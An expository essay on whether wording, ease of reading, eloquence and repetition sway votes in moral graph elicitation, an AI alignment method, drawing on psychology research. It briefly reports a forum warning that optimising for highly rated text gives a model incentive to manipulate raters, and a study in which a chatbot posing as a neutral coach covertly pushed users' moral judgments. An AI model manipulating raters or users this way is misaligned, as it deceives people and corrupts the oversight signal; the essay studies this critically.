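# How wording, length and storytelling affect which moral value people judge wiser

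## How people are asked which of two values is wiser

A presentation effect occurs when the wording or form of a description changes someone's judgment of the same thing. Psychologists have documented such effects for many kinds of judgment. They matter to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act on human intentions or values, because several of its methods depend on ordinary people comparing short texts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, paid raters compare a model's answers, and developers train the model towards the answers the raters favour. In Collective Constitutional AI, members of the public submit and vote on one-line principles for a chatbot.

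In moral graph elicitation, people judge which of two moral values is wiser. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) proposed the method in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* as a way to decide which values should guide a language model when a question has no agreed answer. Participants judge each value from a description that a language model has written, so their votes may reflect the value itself or the way it is described.

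### From an interview to a vote

Klingefjord and colleagues take their idea of a value from the philosopher Charles Taylor. On this account, a value is a criterion that people use in choosing and that matters to them in itself, beyond its usefulness for the choice at hand. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may want a place that is open and allows some intimacy. Only intimacy counts as a value here, because it is the only one of the two criteria that reflects something the person cherishes.

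To find such criteria, the team built a chatbot on OpenAI's model GPT-4. Each participant picks one of three contentious messages that a user might send to ChatGPT. In the first, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In the second, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old behave when he sits at his computer and refuses to do his homework. In the third, someone asks for a description of the weapons that the January 6 rioters used. The chatbot asks the participant what ChatGPT ought to consider in its reply. People usually start with a goal, a rule or a slogan. The chatbot then asks what they look for when they make such choices themselves, what good the rule protects, when they lived by it, and whom they admire for living by it.

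The model uses the participant's answers to write a values card, which has a title, a short summary and a list of attentional policies, meaning what a person with this value pays attention to when choosing. Participants can ask for changes until they are satisfied with the card, and 97% of them reached the stage of having one. The model supplies most of the wording. Klingefjord and colleagues print one interview in full, with a participant who opened by calling abortion murder and ended with a card titled "Religious Adherence". One item on the card concerns feelings of "loyalty and blessing", although the participant never typed either word. The participant accepted the card for conversations with fellow Christians.

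Many people describe the same value, so the system merges near-duplicates. It keeps a pool of standard cards, which starts empty. When a new card arrives, the system finds the closest cards in the pool, and a language model checks whether any of them would direct a person's attention to exactly the same things. If one would, the participant sees that card instead of a new one and rates how well it fits. When the team checked these mergers with participants afterwards, 95% felt that the merged card represented them well. Merging also means that the first wording to reach the pool represents the value for everyone who holds it or votes on it.

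In the last step, the vote, a participant reads two cards and a transition story, a short narrative written by the model about a person who used to choose by one value and now chooses by the other. The participant then says whether that person became wiser, answering yes, no or not sure. Each participant judges three stories, which the system selects because they are close to the participant's own value. *OpenAI x DFT*, an earlier report on the same trial, instead lists four possible votes: a gain in wisdom, a loss, an unrelated or parallel concern, and unsure. The difference matters somewhat because a plain "no" could mean either that the voter thinks the person went backwards or that the voter sees no connection between the two values.

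If a majority agrees that the second value is wiser in some context, for example "when motivation is an issue", the system draws an arrow from the first card to the second. (Under the earlier report's stricter rule, the system also drops an arrow if a substantial minority votes for the opposite direction or the answers vary widely.) The cards and arrows make up the moral graph, from which an algorithm later computes a ranking.

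For the case study, the team recruited 500 Americans to match the country in age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes. The result was a graph of 85 values and 100 arrows. Disagreement was rare. In the earlier report, 71 candidate arrows had enough votes to consider, and the team threw out two of them because voters disagreed about the direction. The 71 and the 100 presumably come from different cuts of the data. This agreement is remarkable for a set of questions that includes abortion, and the team takes it as a sign that Americans share more values than their slogans suggest. But the same pattern would appear if most participants went along with whatever direction a story took.

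Each arrow also rests on few votes. Five hundred people with three stories each can cast at most 1,500 votes, so 100 arrows would get an average of at most 15 votes each. Wording that sways two or three people can decide the result when the vote on an arrow is close.

The team's own checks mostly measure satisfaction. In the follow-up survey, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair position on the graph. These results are good evidence that people accept the process but weak evidence about the effect of wording, because voters won over by a well-told story would presumably also find the outcome fair.

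### What "wiser" means, and what voters may hear

In Klingefjord and colleagues' definition, a person considers value A wiser than value B in a given context if, having learned to choose by A, they no longer need to choose by B there. This can happen because A clarifies what was really important about B, which Taylor calls an epistemic gain. It can also happen because A balances the concern behind B against other concerns, and here the team draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang's writing about more comprehensive values. For instance, a person torn between honesty and tact might arrive at a value that they can use to decide when each should take priority.

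People can prefer one value to another for any reason or none, but to judge it wiser they must think it also achieves what the other was meant to achieve. On the parenting question, participants agreed that moving from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity could be a gain in wisdom, because both aim at something like a sense of achievement and curiosity gets there more effectively. They judged neither igniting curiosity nor fostering a healthy family environment wiser than the other. Many may well have preferred one of the two, but someone who moves from one to the other has shifted focus to a different good, and the first still needs attention. Being more general does not make a value wiser either. *OpenAI x DFT* stresses that its arrows should point to more comprehensive values, and that cards from the same interview process have roughly the same level of detail.

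This matters because a preference alone doesn't show what produced it. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, a later paper whose authors include all three of the original team, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out that an impulse, an addiction, social pressure and a considered conviction can all produce the same ranking. A judgment of wisdom should filter out the first three, because it concerns what somebody has learned.

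What a vote shows depends on how the voter understands the question. Voters say whether a fictional person became wiser, in the everyday sense of the word, and the team treats the answer as a proxy for whether value B has become superfluous. The prompts steer the stories towards the intended kind of change, but Klingefjord and colleagues concede in a footnote that this makes the intended reading more likely without guaranteeing it. The same "yes" could come from a voter who thinks curiosity does everything discipline was for, one who finds the person in the story happier, or one who prefers curiosity to discipline. That last voter might even deny that curiosity makes discipline superfluous, since a child who loves astronomy still has to learn spelling.

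### Two cards side by side

The pair from the parenting question is the one that Klingefjord and colleagues use to illustrate how the stories come about.

| | Inspiring Discipline | Igniting Curiosity |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | ChatGPT should "inspire and instill discipline" | ChatGPT should try to "spark genuine curiosity in the user", and help the user do so for other people |
| Item 1 | EXAMPLES of discipline that can inspire the user | MOMENTS when the user's eyes light up with interest |
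| Item 2 | ROLE MODELS that embody discipline | SIGNS of genuine curiosity in the user |
| Item 3 | STRATEGIES for instilling discipline | OPPORTUNITIES to guide the user towards their passions |
| Item 4 | SENSE OF ACHIEVEMENT that comes from disciplined actions | (none) |

A model that followed the Discipline card would offer examples and methods and point to the satisfaction of having stuck at something. A model that followed the other card would watch for signs of interest and steer towards them. If it also followed the summary, it would help the parent do the same for the child, which has no equivalent in the Discipline card.

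The cards also differ in length, with four items for Discipline and three for Curiosity. Every Discipline item contains the word "discipline" or "disciplined", so a reader learns little about what discipline looks like. Only one Curiosity item contains that card's key word, and the rest of the card describes things one could see, especially the eyes that light up. The word "user" occurs four times on the Curiosity card and once on the Discipline card. Both cards contain approving words, with "inspire", "role models" and "achievement" on the Discipline card and "genuine" (twice) and "passions" on the Curiosity card. But "instill", which appears twice in some form on the Discipline card, suggests something that one person does to another, and nothing on the Curiosity card suggests this.

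These differences can be in content or presentation. The content of a description is what it commits a person to attend to or do, and its presentation is everything that could change while the content stayed the same. The distinction is not always sharp. For example, a fourth item adds content if it names a new thing to attend to, but only changes the presentation if it repeats the third in other words. Both cards contain some repetition. On the Curiosity card, eyes that light up with interest are hardly distinct from signs of genuine curiosity, and on the Discipline card, role models who embody discipline are one kind of inspiring example.

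In *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, a short talk on the method, Klingefjord told listeners that they could ignore a card's title and description, which the model generates, and that the attentional policies were the important part. The software also compares only the policies when it looks for near-duplicates. Voters, however, see the whole card, including the title, and the policies are also phrases that someone could have worded differently.

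For any arrow in the graph, we should ask whether the verdict would survive a change of wording. Let D1 be the original Discipline card and D2 a card with the same content in different words. S(D1) is the share of voters who judge Curiosity wiser when they read it against D1, and S(D2) is the share who do so against D2. The presentation effect is S(D2) − S(D1). Suppose that 80% choose Curiosity over D1 and 65% choose it over D2. The effect is −15 percentage points, which is large, but most voters still choose Curiosity, so the arrow stands. If the shares were 60% and 45%, the effect would be the same size, but Curiosity would lose its majority.

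Some people would change their vote even if the wording stayed the same. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues gave the same people the same moral scenarios in several sessions over two weeks, varying only the order. In the controversial scenarios, people changed their response around 10–18% of the time on average, with a wide spread. Changes were associated with longer response times and harder decisions. The study measured moral choices rather than judgments of wisdom, but Klingefjord and colleagues describe judging which of two values is wiser as difficult, so there is little reason to expect steadier answers there. An experiment with reworded cards would therefore need a comparison group that judges the original cards twice, to separate ordinary changes of mind from effects of the wording.

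### The missing test

Nobody appears to have published such an experiment for moral graph elicitation, though the team knew of the gap from the start. In their remarks on model bias, Klingefjord and colleagues grant that more work is needed to establish how far "participants can be swayed one way or another by a convincing story". They suggest that real stories from participants' interviews might one day replace the generated ones. That would deal with the model's bias, but some participants tell better stories than others, so presentation would still vary between values. *OpenAI x DFT* contains a more demanding version of the same worry. If a very capable AI is one day to propose new values for people to check, it must not be able to produce reasoning that "sounds good" for any transition it chooses. A simple first check would have been to ask GPT-4 for the reverse story, from curiosity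 to discipline, and see how many voters approved of it.

One commenter on *new paper on aligning ai with human values*, the post announcing the work on the forum LessWrong, most wanted to know whether the team had data on how sensible changes to the process affect the results. The discussion also includes a warning that heavily optimising for text that people rate highly would give a model an incentive to manipulate the raters, whatever format the values have.

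The follow-up work has focused on other questions. In *Wise AI*, a grant proposal for the next stage, Klingefjord planned to generate synthetic data, fine-tune an open model on it and have crowd workers evaluate the model. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Research Applications* page lists a large synthetic moral graph as work in progress. The 2025 paper by Edelman and colleagues describes the elicitation procedure again and repeats the 89% figure for fairness, but has no new data on how stories or wording sway voters. Its open research questions include how to tell whether an AI agent gives people genuine moral assistance or subtly manipulates them.

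In that paper, Edelman and colleagues criticise what they call values-as-text, meaning approaches that accept any statement as a value, because slogans and a model's own suggestions slip in unnoticed. The fixed format of values cards should keep these out, and it probably does help with slogans, since "Abortion is murder" is not something a person attends to when choosing. But the test is still needed, because the format restricts what may go on a card and does not restrict how vividly or warmly the model phrases it.

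Two studies from April 2026 are relevant, though neither measured judgments of wisdom. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), younger and older adults judged two dilemmas: whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several, and whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. They then read a language model's case against their own answer. About 32% reversed their judgment on the first dilemma and 37% on the second. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot posed as a neutral ethics coach and discussed an immoral event with each participant, under hidden instructions to push the participant's rating of how immoral it was in a set direction. Shifts of this size would overturn many arrows that rest on 15 votes, but a counterargument adds new reasons as well as new wording,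 so it is unknown how much of the shift comes from presentation alone.

### What people take for signs of wisdom

If voters hear "wiser" in its everyday sense, it helps to know how people ordinarily judge who is wise. *Dimensions of wisdom perception across twelve countries on five continents* (Rudnev, Barrett and colleagues, 2024) examined this in 16 convenience samples. Participants compared ten people, including themselves, on how each would handle a difficult choice with no clear answer. They knew the others only from brief descriptions, for example of a scientist who studies nature and human beings to understand them. The comparisons covered 19 characteristics, from thinking logically to caring for others' feelings. Participants then rated how wise each person was.

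The answers fell along two dimensions that were much the same in all eight cultural regions. Rudnev and colleagues call the first reflective orientation, which includes thinking before acting, thinking logically and in many ways, controlling one's emotions and applying past experience. The second, socio-emotional awareness, includes care for others' feelings, attention to their perspectives and one's own emotions, and the humility to see that one might be wrong. Rated wisdom correlated with reflective orientation at 0.47 and with socio-emotional awareness at only 0.23. When the researchers entered both into one model, the coefficient for reflective orientation was 0.51 and the one for socio-emotional awareness was slightly negative, at −0.15. Participants rated the scientist wiser than the teacher, though they saw the two as about equally reflective and the teacher as more caring. Caring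 added to perceived wisdom only in people who seemed highly reflective. The negative effect was not found everywhere, and in North America, where the moral graph study took place, it was not statistically significant.

These findings are correlations about how people judge other people, and no one rewrote a description to test whether its wisdom rating changed. They may still be relevant to moral graph elicitation, because its voters also judge a person, the one in the story, whom they know only from a few lines of text. A writer can put cues of wisdom in those lines. Someone who pauses, considers a matter from several sides and learns from experience would probably seem wise to readers, and a transition story almost necessarily includes such a person because it describes someone reconsidering. That cue would favour whichever value the person holds at the end.

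Rudnev and colleagues also found a positive correlation of 0.69 between the two dimensions. They connect this with the halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises ratings of specific traits. Approving words on a values card could plausibly have a similar effect, though the study didn't use cards. The Discipline and Curiosity cards offer few cues of reflection. Neither mentions weighing considerations or thinking ahead, and the most striking phrase on the Curiosity card, the one about the eyes, is a cue of feeling. Given the findings about perceived wisdom, such warmth should do little by itself to make a value look wise. If the phrase won votes for Curiosity, it more likely did so because it is pleasant and easy to picture.

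## Ease of reading and eloquent wording

A pleasant, easily pictured phrase may affect how people vote even though it gives them no reason to think a value wise. Psychologists use the term processing fluency for how easy something feels to take in and understand. For several decades they have reported that it influences judgments of truth, risk, trustworthiness, beauty and much else. Okuhara, Ishikawa and colleagues (2017) reviewed 40 publications on the subject in *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency* and concluded that people always judge material more favourably when it is easy to process.

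If this also holds for moral values, voters in moral graph elicitation should tend to prefer the plainer of two cards with the same content. But experiments on moral judgment give this prediction little support, and people sometimes admire a text because they don't fully understand it.

### From an easy sentence to a favourable verdict

Clear print makes letters easy to identify, and common words and simple sentences make the meaning easy to grasp. This ease, called fluency, also depends on the reader's knowledge and expectations. *Fluency, prediction and motivation* (Yoo, Jasko and Winkielman, 2024) gives the example of a shovel that Marcel Duchamp exhibited as art. Someone may find the shovel harder to make sense of in a museum than in a garage, and an art critic will find it easier than a casual visitor does.

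Processing something easily feels slightly good. When people look at something easy to process, the muscle they smile with becomes more active. Ease also feels like familiarity, because familiar things are usually easy to process. This can mislead people into believing they have seen a new word before, which is more likely if an experimenter shows it for longer than the other words.

The reader then treats the feeling as information about what they are judging. This causes mistakes because people notice the feeling more readily than its cause. Their conclusion also depends on the question they are answering. Okuhara and colleagues describe an experiment in which Song and Schwarz gave people identical instructions for an exercise, either in Arial or in a font that imitates brush strokes. Those who read the clear print expected the exercise to take less time and were more willing to make it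 part of their daily routine. People had mistaken how hard the instructions were to read for how hard the exercise was to do. A values card also describes something a person could do, so a clumsily worded value might seem hard to live by. That would not necessarily make it seem less wise, since many people think of wisdom as hard-won.

Surprising ease has more influence than constant ease. Readers rarely notice, for example, how easy it is to read black letters on a white page. Yoo and colleagues explain this with the theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will meet next. In one version of the theory, people feel good when their prediction errors shrink faster than expected. Whittlesea and Williams (1998) showed the effect of surprise with invented words such as "phrawg", which looks like gibberish but sounds like a real word when read aloud. Participants processed such words more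 slowly than real ones, but more often mistakenly believed that they had seen the invented words earlier in the experiment.

For the same reason, fluency effects tend to be larger when each person sees both easy and difficult material than when separate groups see one kind each. Voters on a moral graph read two cards together, so they should notice if one is easier to read. But a single language model writes all the cards in the same format, and any ease of reading that the cards share should not favour one over another.

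People stop relying on the feeling of ease once they trace it to an irrelevant source. Novemsky and colleagues (2007) found that difficult print no longer affected people's choices when they realised the font was making the text hard to read. If an experimenter asks about ease of reading before the vote, the effect under study may therefore disappear, so that question has to come last. The finding also suggests that the influence of wording could be harder to notice than that of print, because readers can easily blame a muddled sentence on the idea, whereas they can blame a bad font on whoever chose it.

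People also usually rely less on such feelings when a topic matters to them personally and they have time to think. Someone with firm views on abortion is presumably less swayed by smooth wording than someone rating trivia.

### Colour contrast and truth

In the best-known experiment on print and belief, *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements that placed a city in a country, such as "Osorno is in Chile", and asked whether each was true. Half of the statements were false. Some appeared in blue or red, which stood out against the white screen, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to see. Participants judged the highly visible statements true more often than chance would predict, and the less visible ones about as often as chance.

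The effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations. If voters' leanings between two cards in a moral graph were normally distributed and evenly split, a shift of this size would raise one card's share of the vote from 50% to about 55%.

Surprise seemed to make the effect larger. Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke (2008) varied whether a statement's contrast matched that of the statements just before it. Contrast affected belief only when it differed from that of the preceding statements, by about half a standard deviation. By the same arithmetic, a shift of that size would move nearly three votes in 15, enough to decide many arrows.

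The link between ease and truth also depends on experience. *Processing of veracity cues* (Antes, Schwan and Huff, 2025) describes an experiment by Unkelbach (2007) that reversed it. Participants first judged simple statements and learned after each one whether they were right. All the true statements were in faint, harder-to-read colours and all the false ones in strong colours. When participants then judged statements whose truth they did not know, they tended to believe the faint ones. People seem to learn from experience whether ease signals truth or falsehood.

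*Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) casts doubt on the basic finding. It reports two online studies based on the idea of the 2008 experiment, one of them preregistered (planned in advance). Participants read the high-contrast statements faster, so the colours did affect ease of reading. But neither the contrast nor a sudden change in it affected whether people believed the statements. Aktepe and Heck then combined their results with the published ones and concluded that the contrast effect may be less robust than researchers had thought.

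Repetition, which also makes a statement easier to process, has a better-supported effect on belief. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (2026) estimates this effect at 0.37 standard deviations across 182 studies, after correction for publication bias. The doubts about colour therefore do not refute the whole theory, but they do mean that we can learn little from print evidence about how much a well-turned sentence would help a values card.

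### Wrongdoing in easy print

Laham, Alter and Goodwin (2009), in *Easy on the mind, easy on the wrongdoer*, extended the idea from truth to morality. Their participants rated how wrong six acts were: a man punching another in a bar, a teacher burning the Australian flag in class, a family eating its dead dog, a man defacing a memorial, a man taunting Jewish sports fans by imitating Hitler, and a brother and sister kissing passionately. Each participant read three stories in easy-to-read print and three in hard-to-read print, so the print sometimes changed from one story to the next and sometimes stayed the same.

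Participants rated an act as less wrong when the print had suddenly become easier to read than when it had suddenly become harder. When the print had not changed, its legibility made no difference. Laham and colleagues think the easier print lowered the ratings, rather than the harder print raising them.

Ease of reading softened people's condemnation of bad acts, but this doesn't show that easy wording would make a good value look wiser. The ease may have produced a pleasant feeling that carried over to the acts, in which case it should help good values too. Or it may have made the acts seem familiar, so that participants condemned them less because they seemed common. In that case easy wording might not help, since a value that seems common need not seem wise. The results fit both explanations because nobody in the experiment rated a good act.

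Other findings suggest that ease of reading could even make a bad act look worse. Okuhara and colleagues report an experiment by Rennekamp in which people read easier or harder versions of a company's financial report. Those who read the easier version reacted more favourably to good news and more unfavourably to bad news.

*Fluency and the perceived ethicality of corporate social (ir)responsibility* (Grolleau, Mzoughi and Wright, 2022) reports three experiments in which people judged company misconduct as less unethical when the description was hard to read. This is the opposite of what Laham's result would suggest. Grolleau and colleagues attribute this to difficult text making people think harder, which dampens their first emotional reaction. The effect appeared only in participants who scored higher on moral relativism, a measure of how far people judge right and wrong by circumstances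 instead of fixed principles. When the companies had done something good, legibility had no effect.

These explanations make different predictions for a values card:

| What ease does | Effect on a wrong act | Effect on a good value |
|---|---|---|
| Creates a pleasant feeling that spreads to the thing judged | Seems less wrong | Seems better |
| Makes the thing judged seem common | Seems less wrong | Seems more ordinary |
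| Gives the content more force | Seems more wrong | Seems better |
| Lets people rely on a first reaction | Seems more wrong | Little change |

The most extensive test of Laham's result, Nadarevic and Kroneisen's *Easy on the mind, easy on the wrongdoer?* (2020), failed to reproduce it in any of five studies with 694 participants in total. The studies included breaches of convention as well as moral violations, and varied legibility through the background in two studies, the font in two more and the spaces between words in the last. Participants' emotional responses to the stories did strongly affect how wrong they thought the acts were.

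Five failures across several kinds of print outweigh one early success. The experiments on companies may have found a real effect, but it is in the opposite direction and seems to depend on who is reading. The most relevant result for moral graph elicitation is the one about good deeds, because values cards describe things that somebody admires. If the legibility of a description made no difference to how ethical a good deed seemed, it probably makes little difference for a value either. The result about emotion suggests that a word that changes how readers feel about a value matters more than one that only makes the sentence faster to read.

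### Does difficult print make people think?

The idea that hard-to-read text makes people deliberate goes back to an experiment by Alter and colleagues (2007), who gave students puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Students did better when the puzzles were in a hard-to-read font. If the idea were right, printing values cards in such a font might help voters look past the wording.

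The finding became famous, but later evidence largely undermined it. *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* (2014) described it as difficult to replicate. Meyer and colleagues (2015) pooled the original experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found that the font had no effect on how many puzzles people solved. Antes and colleagues mention that unusual-looking material catches the eye, which could also explain the benefits that some studies did find.

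A few related results suggest, with some qualifications, that difficult print makes people think more carefully. Song and Schwarz, in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. More people noticed that it should have been Noah when the question was in difficult print. But difficult print also led fewer people to answer an ordinary question correctly. It seems to have made people distrust their first thought, which only helps if that thought is wrong. Díaz-Lago and Matute (2019), in *Hard to read font reduces the causality bias*, found that people who read a task in a difficult font were less inclined to see a causal link where there was none.

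Spears, Fernández-Linsenbarth and colleagues (2018) predicted in *Disfluent fonts lead to more utilitarian decisions in moral dilemmas* that a hard-to-read font would lead people to weigh consequences more and so choose the option with the best overall outcome. They found this only under some conditions. Even a reliable effect would be a poor reason to print values cards in a hard-to-read font, because making voters more utilitarian would favour some values over others.

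### Rhymes and long words

Values cards can all use the same font, but their wording varies. Experiments on wording are therefore more relevant here than experiments on print, though there are fewer of them.

McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000) collected little-known rhyming sayings and wrote a version of each that kept the meaning but lost the rhyme. For example, "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" became "What sobriety conceals, alcohol unmasks". Participants rated the rhyming originals as more accurate descriptions of human behaviour. The advantage shrank when the experimenters warned participants to separate what a saying claimed from its poetic qualities. Fluency theory predicts this reduction when people notice where the pleasant feeling comes from.

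Of all the fluency experiments, this one uses the material closest to a wisdom judgment, since proverbs are what many people mean by folk wisdom. It also comes close to measuring a presentation effect, because the content stays roughly, though not exactly, the same. "Reveals" is the exact opposite of "conceals", while "unmasks" adds a hint of deliberate disguise, so the original is more precise as well as more musical. The rhyming sayings had also survived in print for a long time, and the experimenters' versions had not gone through that selection. Participants rated the sayings for accuracy, and a reader could think a saying about alcohol perfectly accurate without finding it wise.

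Norbert Schwarz argues in *Of fluency, beauty, and truth* (2018) that beauty and truth are connected because people judge both by how easily they can process something. An elegant statement is easy to process, and people can take the resulting pleasure as a sign of beauty or of truth, depending on what they are judging. This would explain why a claim about drinking can seem truer when it rhymes.

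Eloquence often makes a text harder to read, though, and many writers believe that this impresses people. When Oppenheimer (2006) surveyed undergraduates, most admitted to having used more complicated words to seem intelligent. In one experiment, he replaced many of the words in graduate school application essays with longer synonyms. Readers were less willing to admit the applicants whose essays had become more complex, whether the essays were good or bad.

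In another experiment, Oppenheimer used two published translations of the same passage by Descartes, one simpler than the other. Readers of the simpler translation thought the author was more intelligent, whether or not they knew he was Descartes. This test is stronger than the one with essays because both translations came from competent translators. Swapping words for their longest synonyms, as in the essays, produces awkward and often slightly wrong prose, so readers may have been reacting to bad writing.

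Oppenheimer also found that people can overcorrect. When a text was hard to read because the printer was obviously low on toner, readers rated its author as more intelligent than when the print was normal, apparently because they made too much allowance for the bad print. A warning to voters about polished wording could similarly lead them to mark down a value because someone had described it well.

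These experiments suggest that people will judge a values card more favorably if it is gracefully worded and less favorably if it is needlessly complex. Neither effect is directly about wisdom. Oppenheimer's readers judged the writer, whereas voters on a moral graph judge a person in a story and the value that person has adopted.

### Obscurity that passes for depth

Some authors owe part of their reputation to being hard to understand. In *The Guru Effect* (2010), the anthropologist and cognitive scientist Dan Sperber tried to explain why readers often find a text profound when they have failed to understand it. He argued that people assume a message from someone they trust is worth the effort of understanding. So if a sentence by a respected thinker makes no sense at first, readers look for a meaning that would justify the difficulty, and the harder they have to look, the more important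 that meaning seems.

Admiration can then reinforce itself, because readers who have worked hard to understand an author tell others how deep the work is. This gives the next readers more reason to trust it and to blame themselves when they don't understand it. Sperber's argument is theoretical and depends on the speaker's authority. A values card has no famous author, and at most gets some authority from appearing in a research project as a candidate for the wiser value.

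In *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, Pennycook and colleagues (2015) showed that people find depth even in randomly generated sentences. About 280 students rated the profundity of ten sentences from websites that string together impressive words at random, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena". On a scale from 1 ("not at all profound") to 5 ("very profound"), the average rating was 2.6, and more than a quarter of the students gave an average above 3. People who did better on tests of reflective thinking tended to give lower ratings.

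A later study in the same paper added ordinary factual statements, such as that newborn babies require constant attention, and well-known motivational quotations. Participants found the random sentences, which were vague but grand-sounding, more profound than the ordinary statements but less profound than the quotations, which were both well phrased and meaningful. So meaning did have some effect on their judgments.

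The comparison with ordinary statements does not isolate the effect of presentation. A random sentence has no content to restate plainly, and a fact about babies differs from it in subject as well as style. Testing whether ornate wording makes a value look profound would require describing the same value once ornately and once plainly.

### A plain card against an ornate one

Under the Curiosity card, ChatGPT should attend to "MOMENTS when the user's eyes light up with interest". A plainer version would be "moments when the user is clearly interested", and an ornate one might be "moments when the flame of wonder awakens the user's deeper becoming". According to fluency theory, voters should favour the plain wording, or perhaps the original, which is just as easy to read. If voters mistake obscure wording for depth, they should favour the ornate version.

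The two predictions conflict less than they seem to, because a text can be difficult in more than one way. "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" has only four words and a simple structure, so it is easy to read and becomes difficult only when a reader asks what it means. A reader who never asks can find it both easy and profound. In Oppenheimer's essays, the long words made it harder for readers to find the meaning they were looking for. This difference may largely explain why ornament helped in one case and hurt in the other, although no experiment appears to have compared the two directly.

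The effect of reading difficulty also depends on what people are asked to judge. Difficulty can count in favour of something when people expect it to be rare or demanding. Thompson and Ince (2013) found that consumers thought a service provider more skilled when they read about the service in a difficult font, and Magnini and Kim (2016) found that restaurants seemed more upmarket when the menu was harder to read. By contrast, the people who read about an exercise in difficult print were less willing to take it up. A voter who thinks a wise value is one that helps people live well may therefore favour a value that is easy to read, while a voter who thinks of wisdom as rare insight may favour one that is harder to read. Voters in moral graph elicitation judge whether the person in a story became wiser, and they could understand "wiser" in either way.

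Yoo and colleagues add that people sometimes want to be puzzled, as visitors to an art gallery often do, and sometimes want to reach a particular conclusion. When they want a particular conclusion, the content can outweigh ease of reading. A participant whose own card is about religious adherence is unlikely to abandon it because a secular alternative has a nicer rhythm. Wording probably matters most to voters with no strong preference between two values, and those voters also settle close votes.

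The format of the cards should limit the worst obscurity, because an attentional policy has to name something a person could notice. People can see that a user is interested, but nobody knows what to look for in a "deeper becoming", and a voter who imagines using the ornate card will soon notice the problem. The ornate version therefore loses some content as well as changing the presentation. A card's title and summary are less constrained, since they do not have to tell anyone what to look for.

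The experiments in this section measured whether people thought a statement true, an act wrong, an author intelligent or a sentence profound. None had people rate wisdom. Profundity seems closest to wisdom, but advice can be wise without being profound, such as the advice to sleep on a decision.

Some indirect evidence suggests that plain wording would do better. Rudnev and colleagues found that people who seem reflective and logical tend to look wise, and Oppenheimer found that readers thought plainer writers were more intelligent. If voters judge the person who holds a value partly by the wording of the card, clear language should help that person look wise. But this inference combines studies of two different judgments, and it assumes that voters attribute a card's style to someone who did not write it. A direct test would give voters plain and ornate versions of the same card, and ask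 one group which value is wiser and another which is more profound. If ornate wording made the value seem more profound but not wiser, that would suggest voters can tell the two qualities apart.

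## Repetition and familiar phrases

People are more likely to believe a statement they have seen or heard before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. If the effect extends to judgments of wisdom, a value could win votes because its phrases are familiar from public life or from earlier in the same session.

Repetition might also make a value less appealing. People who repeatedly read about the same misconduct condemn it slightly less, so a value that appeals to readers because it warns them of some wrong could appeal to them less each time they read it.

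### Believing what one has heard before

In an early study of repetition, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) asked people to rate the validity of plausible statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. One false statement was that divorce exists only in technically advanced societies. The later occasions mixed repeated statements with new ones. According to Riesthuis and Woods (2023), in *That's just like, your opinion, man*, participants rated the repeated statements as more valid, whether or not they were true.

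Dechêne and colleagues (2010) combined 51 studies and found that people rated repeated statements 0.53 standard deviations truer than new ones. The 2026 *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* gives a lower figure of 0.37, probably partly because it corrected for publication bias. In an earlier review, 96% of the studies had reported significant results, which suggests such bias. By the calculation used above for print, a shift of 0.37 would raise a card's share of an evenly split vote from 50% to about 64%. That assumes repetition affects votes on wisdom as strongly as it affects ratings of truth, which is doubtful.

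Repeating a statement makes people more likely to believe it, even when they have the relevant knowledge or experimenters pay them to be accurate. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* (2024) found this effect among people whose own views contradicted the claims. Repetition doesn't reliably increase belief in extremely implausible statements, such as that the Earth is a perfect square. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people statements up to 27 times, and belief rose with the number of showings. Henderson concluded in a thesis that the effect is robust but shrinks with time.

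Repetition has a smaller later effect if people judge a statement's truth when they first see it (about 0.10) than if they do an unrelated task (0.42). This protection seems to wear off after about two days. General warnings that some statements may be false made no detectable difference in the meta-analysis, so telling voters to ignore familiar phrases would probably not help much.

### Why repetition persuades

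Perhaps people recognise a statement and take that as a sign that it is true. This is reasonable, since people tend to repeat the true account more often than any one false alternative. Other researchers emphasise fluency, the feeling of ease discussed in the previous section. Stump, Rummel and Voss (2021), in *Is it all about the feeling?*, falsely told some participants that hidden images between the statements could affect their mood. Repetition raised belief less among these participants, presumably because they attributed the faint pleasure of easy reading to the images.

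Unkelbach and Rom's referential theory explains the effect through memory. Someone who reads that the Pan-American Highway is the longest road in the world may already connect the highway with roads, but not with "longest". Reading the statement links these ideas in memory, so they seem to fit together better the next time. On this theory, the effect should occur even when the wording changes, as long as the meaning stays the same. Studies that repeated only the gist found an effect of 0.63, compared with 0.36 for exact repetition, but there were only 16 gist results and the difference was not statistically significant.

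Fluency can also explain this, because repetition makes ideas as well as words easier to process. Under either explanation, rewording a card would not fully remove the advantage of a value whose message people have heard for years.

### Facts, opinions and values

In 1989, Arkes and colleagues repeated opinions to people, such as the view that competition in schools is not good for young children. About 55 articles cite their study as evidence that the illusory truth effect applies to opinions, but Riesthuis and Woods point out that the key result was not statistically significant.

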